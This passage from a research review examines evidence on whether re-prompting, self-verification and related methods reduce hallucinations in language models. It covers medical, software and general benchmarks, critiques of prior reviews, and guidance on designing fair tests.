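| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 61.1 | 32.2 → 10.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 → 52.2 | 40.5 → 19.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 75.8 | 14.8 → 9.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The share of right answers fell in every model, so errors fell because the models abstained more, not because they found the right answer more often. But the trained check was usually more selective than sampling. The improvement was largest for Qwen2.5-3B, which had withheld most of its right answers with sampling. The trained model also checks its answer within a single response, without a separate prompt for each step.

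The trained check's advantage over sampling carried over to questions from other sources, although for Gemma-2-9B it was small on all three datasets. Altinisik and colleagues combine precision and the share of previously right answers that the model still gives into one score. On this score, the best version of the check beat sampling by 0.8 points on TriviaQA, 0.5 on HotpotQA and 1.5 on FreshQA. The model had trained only on TriviaQA, so what it learned doesn't seem to be specific to those questions.

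Training a model on checks from another family worked badly. When Gemma-2-9B learned from Qwen2.5-7B's examples, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions, compared with 15% after training on its own examples. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that model families represent uncertainty differently. A developer may not be able to train every model on one set of checks.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn this kind of reasoning in training because prompting for it doesn't work well enough, but their evidence doesn't quite support that. The prompts they tested disturbed the model with an unrelated question, and their main comparisons didn't run VeriFY's own steps as a series of prompts on the untrained model. That comparison would have shown how much of the benefit came from the procedure itself and how much from training. All the models also had at most 12 billion parameters,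 and larger models might follow a checking prompt better.

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model that already uses the method, an Arabic and English model with 27 billion parameters from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where the team behind VeriFY also works. The Fanar team first looked for questions on which an intermediate version of the model hallucinated. They trained the model to say that it didn't know when the whole answer was invented, and if only part was, they rewrote the answer to add a warning and direct the user to reliable sources. They then added training examples with the same sequence of answer, test question, revised answer and consistency judgement.

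It isn't clear how much the checks helped. On the hallucination part of a safety evaluation, where higher scores are better, the Fanar model scored 59.5. Gemma-3-27B-it, Google's chat version of the model on which Fanar is built, scored 58.3, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 72.1. Fanar's 1.2-point lead over Gemma is small and may have another cause, because the two models differ in nearly all of their later training. To measure the effect of the checking examples, Abbas and colleagues would need to train the same model with and without them.

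### Reasoning models and factual errors

Stav and colleagues suggest that the Gemini Pro models may have gained little because they already correct themselves while reasoning. This explanation is plausible for puzzles, where a model can test several solutions before answering. It applies less well to questions about facts the model never learned, where reasoning can at best lead it to abstain.

Reasoning models differ in how often they abstain. In OpenAI's comparison of two reasoning models, the older o4-mini almost always guessed and made nearly three times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both were small models from 2025, so their error rates may not match those of current flagship models.

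The chemistry experiments by Polat and colleagues tested models closer to current systems and found that adding Chain-of-Verification made little difference. But those results cover a narrow subject and average over models with very different error rates, so they don't establish whether a checking prompt still helps the best models with ordinary factual questions.

Some re-prompts ask a model to keep its answer only if it is confident, which works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested this on a small scale with six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. Each model read three students' answers to an exam question about happiness and matched them to the writers' ages and genders. In the basic version of the task, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and stated an average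 confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and stated an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong.

Guessing a writer's age is very different from recalling a fact, and three texts are far too few to estimate how reliable these models' confidence is in general. Still, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident of the six models, yet it mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations after Lee revealed the right ages. A user who saw only such an explanation could easily mistake it for evidence that the model can catch its own errors.

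## Studies in medicine and other specialised fields

In medicine and software, extra rounds of checking have usually reduced errors slightly, but have sometimes introduced a few new ones. The most convincing medical gains came when the model could compare its answer with a patient's records. In an early medical study, human raters saw only a small improvement, although automatic scores suggested much larger gains.

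### A loop that writes its own background notes

In *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a loop in which the model writes down relevant medical facts before it answers. The model uses no search engine, so the facts come from its own memory.

The model first writes a short background text about the question, and a program scores how factual the text is. If the score is too low, the next prompt includes the score, a statement that the text is "not strongly supported by empirical evidence" and a request for a better version. The model then uses the text to answer the question in one paragraph. Another program scores how consistent the answer is with the text, and a low score again leads to a request for revision. Finally, a program compares the meaning of the answer with that of the question. If they differ too much,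 the answer probably does not address the question, and the whole process starts again. Each stage can normally run up to three times.

For a background text $k$ made up of the words $k_1, \dots, k_m$, the factuality score is

$$F(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(k_t \mid k_{<t},\, T(D,Q)),$$

where $T(D,Q)$ is a prompt that contains the question $Q$ and one to three examples $D$ of factual medical text. The score is high when a language model finds each word probable, given the words before it. It involves no evidence, so the program has no basis for telling the model that its text lacks empirical support. A confident misconception would pass this test, as it would pass the probability rule in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues.

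The consistency check may have had little effect. It led to a revision only if the score fell below −5, but the same models' answers without the loop averaged between −1.7 and −3.3 on this measure.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

Ji and colleagues ran the loop on ChatGPT and three small open models: Vicuna, Alpaca-LoRA and MedAlpaca, which has extra training on medical text. They left out a fifth model, Robin-medical, because it did so badly without the loop. When asked who can get eczema, for example, it produced a list of multiple-choice options. The questions came from PubMedQA, which draws on research articles, and from four sets about general health, diseases and medicines (MedQuAD, MEDIQA 2019, LiveMedQA 2017 and MASH-QA).

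The main automatic measure used a model trained on biomedical text. It gave an answer 1 if the answer followed from the reference material, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it contradicted the material. The average score rose in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by between 0.01 and 0.37. On PubMedQA, Ji and colleagues also tested a version in which the model wrote the background text and the answer once, without any scoring or revision:

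| Model | Direct answer | Background text, no revision | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Writing the background text didn't help by itself, so the gain came from the extra rounds, though it is less clear what made them useful. When the re-prompts asked only for a refinement, without naming the fault, the scores fell to 0.49 for Vicuna and 0.55 for ChatGPT. Naming the fault but leaving out the numerical score made almost no difference. But when the same judge scored each sentence separately, leaving out the number lowered the scores more than leaving out the fault.

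The human ratings covered only Vicuna and ChatGPT on PubMedQA. Three people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each answer. They needed a good record on the site but no medical training, and they could consult the source material and medical reference sites. The share of sentences that contradicted these sources, or that the raters couldn't verify, fell from 8.7% to 7.4% for Vicuna and from 8.1% to 6.3% for ChatGPT. The larger reduction was about a fifth, and the Vicuna comparison used 50 answers with the loop and 50 without. The share of answers rated as on topic but not addressing the question fell from 6% to 2% for Vicuna but only from 18% to 17.3% for ChatGPT, a difference equivalent to one rating in 150.

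The published examples suggest why the automatic scores rose so much more. One question was whether carbon dioxide in the breath of extremely small newborns is a good guide to the level in their arteries. Vicuna first answered that it may not be reliable, and after the loop that the two measurements are likely to be reliable indicators of each other. The study behind the question found good agreement within a particular range, which the new answer left out. In another example, ChatGPT first said that it could find no evidence for a method of telling a blood clot from plaque in an artery, and after the loop it described promising research. In both cases the loop replaced caution with a confident yes, and the reference answer happened to be yes. The measure gives the same credit to a lucky guess as to a fact that the model recovered.

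### One cautionary sentence

A much simpler change to the first prompt can also reduce errors. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave six models 300 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case contained one invented detail, such as a disease or laboratory test that doesn't exist. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it accepted or elaborated on the detail. A response passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as a possible error or avoided mentioning it.

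Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a news report on the study by Omar and colleagues, gives hallucination rates of between 50% and 82.7% across the six models. A distilled (smaller) version of DeepSeek had the highest rate, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 53%. The researchers then added a one-line warning to the prompt that the input might contain inaccuracies. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature had no real effect.

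This is a single instruction, and the model still answers only once. It removed a third of the errors on average, a larger share than human raters found for Ji and colleagues' loop. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a model can avoid a planted error just by doubting what the user wrote, which doesn't help with errors in its own knowledge. But if one sentence in the first prompt can do this much, experiments on extra rounds should compare them with a well-worded single prompt. Ji and colleagues compared their loop only with direct answers and with reduced versions of itself.

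The warning may also lead models to flag true details as doubtful, which this test couldn't detect. Every case contained a false detail, so a model that flagged everything would have scored very well. In a clinic, most details are true, and a model that flags real diagnoses would be a nuisance and possibly harmful.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies the experiment as not mimicking real-world use because the researchers planted the errors. That seems a little harsh, since a typing mistake or a misheard symptom could put a similar error into a real record. But because the errors were planted, the rates can't be read as error rates for ordinary medical questions.

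Newer models may resist planted errors better. In *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a benchmark of planted misinformation in high-risk fields, the best model averaged 94.7% accuracy, excluding meaningless responses. The cases and scoring differ from those of Omar and colleagues, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

### Ten rounds of reflection on exam questions

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tests repeated self-checking more directly. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini first reasoned step by step to an answer. The next prompt told the model to act as a critical reviewer and look for factual errors and flaws in its logic. If it found none, the process stopped. Otherwise it gave a new answer and reviewed that, for up to ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the answer key before and after self-review.

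| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273 from US licensing exams) | 87.8 → 88.8 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| HeadQA (244 from Spanish specialist exams) | 91.4 → 90.6 | 79.1 → 79.1 |
| PubMedQA (500 from research abstracts) | 70.8 → 69.0 | 71.6 → 69.6 |

These changes amount to about two more right answers out of 2,017 questions for GPT-4o and five more for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy usually settled after a few rounds, but GPT-4o mini's scores on MedQA went up and down without a clear trend.

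The effect is small partly because the models rarely rejected their own answers. GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its first answers on every set. On PubMedQA, about 29% of those answers were wrong, so it must have accepted nearly half of its errors at the first review, and possibly far more. Allowing up to ten rounds doesn't correct an error that the model accepts in the first.

### Checking answers against a patient's records

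Self-critique did better when the model could reread the source of the answer. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) used 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, which describe a patient's stay and treatment. A typical question asks which medicines the patient went home with. The summary was in the prompt, so wrong answers usually came from misreading or omitting something in it rather than from a gap in medical knowledge.

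The model answered and then looked for the most significant error in its answer. If it found none, it kept the answer. If it found one, it received a description of the error and a good answer to a question about a similar patient, then wrote a correction. Finally, it compared the correction with the original and kept the original if the correction seemed to contain more errors. GPT-4o judged whether the answers matched the reference answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, adjusted for GPT-4o's judging mistakes.

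| Model | First answer | After self-critique | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9 | 85.9 | below 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1 | 94.1 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 92.8 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 98.0 | 0.07 |

All five models improved, three of them significantly. Llama's two-point gain is more impressive than it looks, because at 92% accuracy a procedure has to correct wrong answers at about twelve times the rate at which it spoils right ones just to break even. The ability to reread the summary and reject bad corrections probably kept the number of spoiled answers low.

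The procedure combined re-prompting with an example from another case, which the correction step supplied. Examples without self-critique brought little improvement, as did telling the model to extract the evidence before answering, so neither explains the gain by itself. The correction prompt also asked for two or three sentences based strictly on the summary. No such limit appears in the descriptions of the single-prompt versions, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers.

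The size of the gains also depends on how reliably GPT-4o judged the answers. It agreed with the majority of three medical students on 94 of 100 answers, but the students often disagreed with one another. The adjustment increases every gain by a quarter, and one of the two error rates used in it is based on only 13 wrong answers. According to the description of the sample, GPT-4o had marked 37 of the 100 answers wrong, but in the published counts it marked 15 wrong.

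Supplying the text helps only if the model can use it. BioMistral, a model trained on medical papers, can process only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and long summaries left little room for the critique. When asked to find its mistake, BioMistral often produced unrelated medical facts. In an earlier run without self-critique, its accuracy was 74% for patients with one summary and 39% for those with three.

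### A yes/no check in a study of kidney injury

Medical researchers already use self-checks, sometimes without testing them. In *Integration of machine learning and large language models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the records of 4,565 intensive-care patients to look for factors that predict kidney injury after heart surgery. They selected candidate factors with two statistical methods, then had six language models, including ChatGPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, explain how each factor might affect the kidneys.

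To reduce hallucinations, a second prompt gave the model the factor's name and the explanation from the first round, and asked whether the two reasonably matched. The model had to answer "yes", or "no" with a corrected explanation. A factor stayed on the list if at least four of the six models classified it the same way.

Li and colleagues write that this method ensures the reliability of each output, but they didn't measure its benefit. The main text doesn't report results without the check or how many explanations the check changed. The prompt also shows the model its draft and asks a question that invites the answer yes, a form of question that did poorly in the tests of Chain-of-Verification.

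A model that only checks whether a factor's name and description fit together can't detect when patient data show the opposite relationship. In one result, the models described furosemide, a drug that makes the body lose water, as an independent risk factor for kidney injury when doctors give too much of it. In the patients' data, furosemide was associated with less severe injury, and in the final risk formula it has the largest weight of any factor, in the direction of lower risk. The explanation may still be right about excessive doses.

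The models' verdicts affected the final list of 18 factors, although this check had not been tested. Gentamicin levels didn't differ significantly between patients with and without kidney injury (p = 0.67), but the factor stayed on the list because the models and a kidney specialist rated it plausible. Gentamicin is known to harm kidneys, so keeping it may have been the right decision.

### Invented packages and working programs

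In software, a common and easily defined hallucination is a package that doesn't exist. Packages are ready-made code that programs download from a public registry. If a model tends to invent a particular package name, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name, and anyone who follows the model's suggestion will install it.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) tested two ways to reduce the number of packages that models invent when writing code in the programming language Rust. One added the five most relevant real packages to the prompt before the model wrote any code. The other added one round in which a review prompt asked the model to check its output for problems and revise it. The table gives the rate of invented packages, with the baseline calculated from the changes reported in the paper.

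| Model | Baseline | List of real packages | Review prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21.9% | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| OpenCoder | 19.3% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.1% | 20.4% | 17.8% |

The review prompt worked better than the list for all three models, though outside information has generally helped more than self-checking. The list's five packages, chosen for relevance, may often have left out the one the program needed. But the review removed only 11–15% of the invented packages, and a rate of 17% or more is still far too high for anyone to install packages without looking them up.

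Other methods have reduced hallucination further, though on different models and tests. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites earlier experiments where retrieval reduced one DeepSeek model's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 12.2%, and further training on examples without invented packages lowered the rate to 2.7% for some models. *PackMonitor* itself proposes monitoring package names as the model generates them, which would prevent the error instead of asking the model to find it afterwards.

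*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) tested a method it calls Self-Refine, in which the model explains the task in its own words before writing the code, rather than revising a draft. The method reduced hallucinations, which here include code that conflicts with the instructions, but also the share of programs that passed their tests. Seventeen programs that had originally worked and contained no hallucinations failed when the method was used. The paper attributes this to the limited reasoning ability of the small, 1.3-billion-parameter model, which carried early mistakes into later steps. A larger model might not have this problem.

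### Which features of a field matter

Specialised work involves many rare facts, and models seem to make more errors on these in every field. Ji and colleagues took 100 answers and looked up the main terms of the questions, usually disease names, in Google's record of word frequencies in printed books. The terms were rarer in questions that had led to bad answers. This agrees with the chemistry results, where errors were concentrated among recently reported compounds.

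A model that is given a source text can read the facts instead of recalling them, and the discharge summary results are the best evidence that self-critique can then help even fairly accurate models. A source text isn't always enough, since BioMistral had trouble with long records. It also doesn't help with errors in the text itself, such as the invented diseases in the cases from Omar and colleagues, unless something leads the model to treat the text as unreliable.

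When a public record lists what exists, as with packages and scientific references, checking it is more reliable than asking the model again. The same is probably true of legal citations, since a database can show that a court case doesn't exist. Deciding whether a real case supports an argument takes judgement, and a second prompt might help or harm there. None of these experiments tested re-prompting in law or finance, and Ji and colleagues used only English questions. Their results may not carry over to languages with less training text, where more facts would be rare.

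None of the medical experiments had practising doctors compare answers from before and after the extra rounds. They relied instead on crowd workers, medical students, answer keys and GPT-4o to judge whether the answers had improved. All of these scores count errors equally, but a doctor might care more about which errors remained than about the average number, because a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date of admission.

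## Reviews of the evidence and the flaws they find in it

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions, mainly because they judge the experiments by different standards. The strictest review found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets a model to correct itself on general tasks. A later review of healthcare studies reports improvements of 20–35% for similar procedures, but it is unclear what improved or which experiments the range comes from.

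### Unrealistic and unfair experiments

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews work published up to May 2024. Kamoi and colleagues argue that researchers often fail to separate three questions that need different experiments: whether a model can improve its best first answer using only its own abilities, whether it can do so with outside information such as search results, and whether the final answer is better than what other methods produce.

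They call an experiment unfair unless it starts from the best first answer, meaning one made with as much effort and information as the correction step gets. In the Self-Refine experiments, for instance, some of the worked examples in the first prompt had wrong labels or didn't fit the task, while the correction prompts had suitable ones. In experiments on removing harmful content, researchers often didn't ask for harmless text until the revision. A gain in such a test may show only that the first prompt was poor.

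RARR is also unfair in this sense, because it searches the web only when it revises, and the model could have searched before answering. The experiment can still show that the final text is better than another method's, but not that revising adds any benefit beyond that of searching.

Kamoi and colleagues classify CRITIC as fair because its first answers could also draw on a web search. That is true of the runs that started from ReAct's answers, but not of those in which ChatGPT first answered from memory.

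Kamoi and colleagues call experiments "unrealistic" if they use information no user would have, and don't accept them as evidence on any of the three questions. The experiments with RCI Prompting, a method for computer tasks and everyday knowledge, used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, as the experiments with oracle labels did. In one Reflexion experiment, the model received feedback based on a comparison of its answer with the correct one.

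Kamoi and colleagues don't consider a test unfair merely because the revised answer took more computation. But a claim that revision is better than other methods requires a comparison with a method that uses a similar amount of computation, such as a vote among several answers. Many studies lacked this comparison. Huang and colleagues made it for debate and found that voting performed better.

### When correction works

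After excluding unfair and unrealistic experiments, Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major work shows successful self-correction from prompting alone in general tasks. They attribute this to poor feedback, since models can usually improve an answer when given reliable criticism but are bad at producing that criticism themselves.

The reviews make an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can verify a solution by doing the arithmetic. Another exception is lists, because a model can check each entry separately, as it does in Chain-of-Verification (CoVe). Correction also works with reliable outside feedback, or after training on enough examples of good feedback, though many of the training methods used more than 100,000 examples.

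The review's standard for fairness is sound, but the review doesn't separate corrected errors from deleted ones. It counts CoVe as effective self-correction on lists, although the improvement came from removing names. It also gives CoVe's main model as PaLM 540B, but Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B. The lack of positive evidence from fair tests in May 2024 doesn't prove that correction by prompting can't work. Most of the studies it covers used simple feedback prompts, and Kamoi and colleagues suggest that better ones might help.

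### What later work adds or disputes

Tie and colleagues view earlier research more favourably, citing gains from fair prompts and low randomness. Those gains were real but mostly small. Stav and colleagues argue that asking which tasks benefit from self-correction makes more sense than asking whether it works in general. Their argument builds on the exceptions in the 2024 review.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared revised answers with answers the same model produced by starting over, a control that most earlier studies lacked. On 709 four-option mathematics questions, revising was not significantly better than starting over for any of five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was slightly but significantly worse. Human annotators given the same chance to revise raised their average accuracy from 83% to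 88%.

Tao and colleagues argue that the models failed because revision can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer without outside information. But the human annotators improved when they revised their own answers, and they had no outside information either. Extra thought can help a person or a model make better use of the information in the question, as it did on the logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues tested. Tao and colleagues' experiment shows that these models didn't benefit from revision on these questions, not that no model could.

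*Self-Correction Bench* found that models often leave errors in their own work that they would correct in someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5% for this "blind spot" across 14 open models. If that applies more widely, the feedback that Kamoi and colleagues describe is poor partly because models don't use an ability they have.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found that only 35% of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. In the other papers, a hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1924" could also count as a hallucination. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

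Kim and colleagues also tested whether errors persist when the question's wording, the instructions or the level of randomness changes. They put factual questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. About 62% of the models' initial errors were recoverable, meaning that the model answered correctly under at least one variation. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 4% of the errors that persisted under every variation. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

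Kim and colleagues therefore recommend trying other wordings before adding outside information. This order is reasonable for a researcher but less useful to someone who doesn't know the answer. The experimenters could recognise the one wording that produced the right date, whereas a user would see only different dates.

General surveys are less useful for judging whether these methods work. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) groups iterative refinement and CoVe under reasoning-based methods of reducing hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) criticises earlier surveys for mostly summarising such methods and overlooking their limits.

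### The 20–35% range in healthcare

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025, ten of which covered self-reflection. They rated 11 of the 44 as high quality, 26 as moderate and seven as low. They didn't combine the results statistically, because the studies differed too much in design and measures.

In their table, 20–35% is the reduction in hallucinations from self-reflection. In their text, it is the improvement in factual accuracy. These are different quantities. Suppose that every answer is either right or a hallucination, and take 25% as a figure within the range:

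| Accuracy before | After 25% fewer hallucinations | After a 25% relative rise in accuracy | After a rise of 25 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 85% | 100% | Impossible |

If a model can also withhold answers, hallucinations can fall by 25% without any rise in accuracy.

In the medical experiment by Ji and colleagues, the size of the improvement depends heavily on how it is measured. Human raters found hallucinations in 8.1% of ChatGPT's sentences before the loop and 6.3% after it. In relative terms, the share of sentences with hallucinations fell by 22%, but the share without them rose by only 2%, from 91.9% to 93.7%.

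This is also the closest the cited studies come to explaining the range. The same ratings give a 15% reduction for Vicuna, which is below the range. Basu and Huynh cite no study for either end of the range. They report a 38% reduction in the most serious errors for Chain-of-Medical-Thought, but that is above the range, and the method makes the model's reasoning follow the steps of a clinical diagnosis.

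They write that CoVe performed best of all the self-reflection methods but give no figure for it. They cite a paper by Gadiko that discusses the method, and their reference list doesn't include the original experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues. So readers can't use the article alone to trace the 20–35% range to particular results, and the range isn't a sound basis for predicting how self-reflection would perform in a clinic.

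Other figures have the same problem. For systems with human reviewers, the table gives 85–95% as the reduction in hallucinations, while the text gives it as the level of accuracy. Seven of the 44 studies are themselves systematic reviews, so some experiments may count more than once. In the scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, only five of the 21 sources were empirical studies or model evaluations, so there may be little evidence to combine.

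### Guessable answers and unreliable graders

Some of these problems come from the tests. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions have two to 13 options, and random guessing scores 22.6%.

A model may do better than that without having learned the facts. A false option may state a popular misconception plainly while the true one denies or qualifies it. If the options are "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and "There is no good evidence that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", a model can guess the answer from the cautious wording. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) lists negation, hedging, length and appeals to authority among such surface features. A re-prompt that makes a model more cautious could therefore raise its score without correcting any misconception. This weakens the evidence from the five-point gains that Krishna and colleagues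 found on this benchmark.

Written answers avoid multiple-choice options but need a grader. According to *No One Size Fits All* (2026), the written-answer version of TruthfulQA can use two specially trained GPT-3 models, one to judge whether an answer is truthful and the other how informative it is. The paper warns that the models' verdicts aren't the same as accuracy.

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly would then score 63%. If revision makes the wrong answers more convincing and the grader accepts 20% of them, the score rises to 65% even though no answer has improved. That two-point rise is as large as many of the gains from re-prompting.

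A score can also improve because answers contain less, as happened with CoVe's shorter lists. Kim and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting hallucinations flag expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore appear effective by flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

### What 55 questions can show

Suppose a model answers 33 of 55 questions correctly, a score of 60%. A rough 95% confidence interval is

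$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{55}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.13,$$

or about 47% to 73%. If a second model scored 70% on a different 55 questions, the ten-point difference could easily be chance.

Testing the same questions before and after a re-prompt is more informative, because only the changed answers matter. But if the re-prompt corrected eight wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong, accuracy would rise by nine points, and an exact test would still give a p-value of about 0.23, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

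CoVe's harder list test had 55 questions, but its initial precision of 12% was calculated from about 250 entries in the original drafts. The margin of error around that figure would be about four points if the entries were independent, and nearly nine if all the entries for a question were right or wrong together. The true margin is somewhere between the two, since a model that can name one Mexican animated horror film can probably name others. The rise to 22% is therefore probably real, but the one-point difference between the two-step and factored versions is too small to show that either is better.

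### Advice to make ChatGPT check itself

Supercar Blondie's *This prompt will make sure ChatGPT tells the truth all the time* passes on advice from a *Forbes* article by Jodie Cook, the founder of Coachvox. One follow-up prompt tells ChatGPT to list its factual claims, write a checking question for each, answer the questions independently, and rewrite the answer using only what it can verify. The article cites research on "chain of verification" to support this, but doesn't name the model or the tasks in that research.

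Dhuliawala and colleagues mainly tested Llama 65B, using lists, short factual answers and biographies. They used ChatGPT for illustrations and as a comparison, but did not test whether the full method improved ChatGPT's answers. The article correctly reports their finding that a model can answer narrow questions more accurately than it writes lists.

The suggested prompt differs from the version that worked best on lists. It is a single follow-up message, so the draft stays in the conversation even if the model is told to answer "independently". On the harder lists, checking with the draft in view helped much less than giving each question its own prompt. Even the best version left more than a quarter of the facts in biographies unsupported, far short of "the truth all the time". The article is more careful than its headline and adds that no prompt can replace human judgement.

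More serious publications give the same advice. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* presents CoVe as a way to reduce hallucinations, although none of the four tasks it was originally tested on was medical. To support its broader case for iterative prompting, the IBM guide by Suruliraj cites a company that cut the time to resolve support tickets by 25%. That company's staff repeatedly refined their prompts, and the figure measures speed, not hallucination.

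### The minimum design of a fair test

A fair test of a re-prompt needs a good first prompt, one that states the task clearly and allows the model to say "I don't know". It then needs to compare the following procedures on the same questions:

| Procedure | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| One answer to the good first prompt | Shows what the model can do without revision |
| The same answer, followed by the re-prompt | Measures the effect of revision |
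| Several fresh answers at the same total cost, combined by a vote | Shows whether extra computation alone explains the gain |
| One answer to a prompt that includes the same search results, if the procedure uses search | Separates the value of the information from the value of revising |

In their checklist, Kamoi and colleagues require most of this and prohibit using the correct answers during revision. They also recommend measuring directly how well the model detects its own errors.

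The questions should call for written answers and include both familiar and obscure facts. The experimenter should record whether each answer was right, wrong or withheld, both before and after the re-prompt. For longer texts, the experimenter should instead count the true, false and missing facts in each version. People should check a sample of the grader's verdicts without knowing which answers are revised, since a grader may be more lenient towards one version.

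Detecting a small gain in accuracy requires a large test. If a re-prompt changes 6% of all answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, accuracy rises by two percentage points. An experimenter would need about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual significance threshold. The test should also cover several current models and report results for each, because the average can rise even when one model gets worse.

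Kamoi and colleagues hold studies that find no benefit to a similar standard, requiring them to use strong correction prompts. If a study tried only "Are you sure?" and it failed, that wouldn't show that a better follow-up prompt would fail too.
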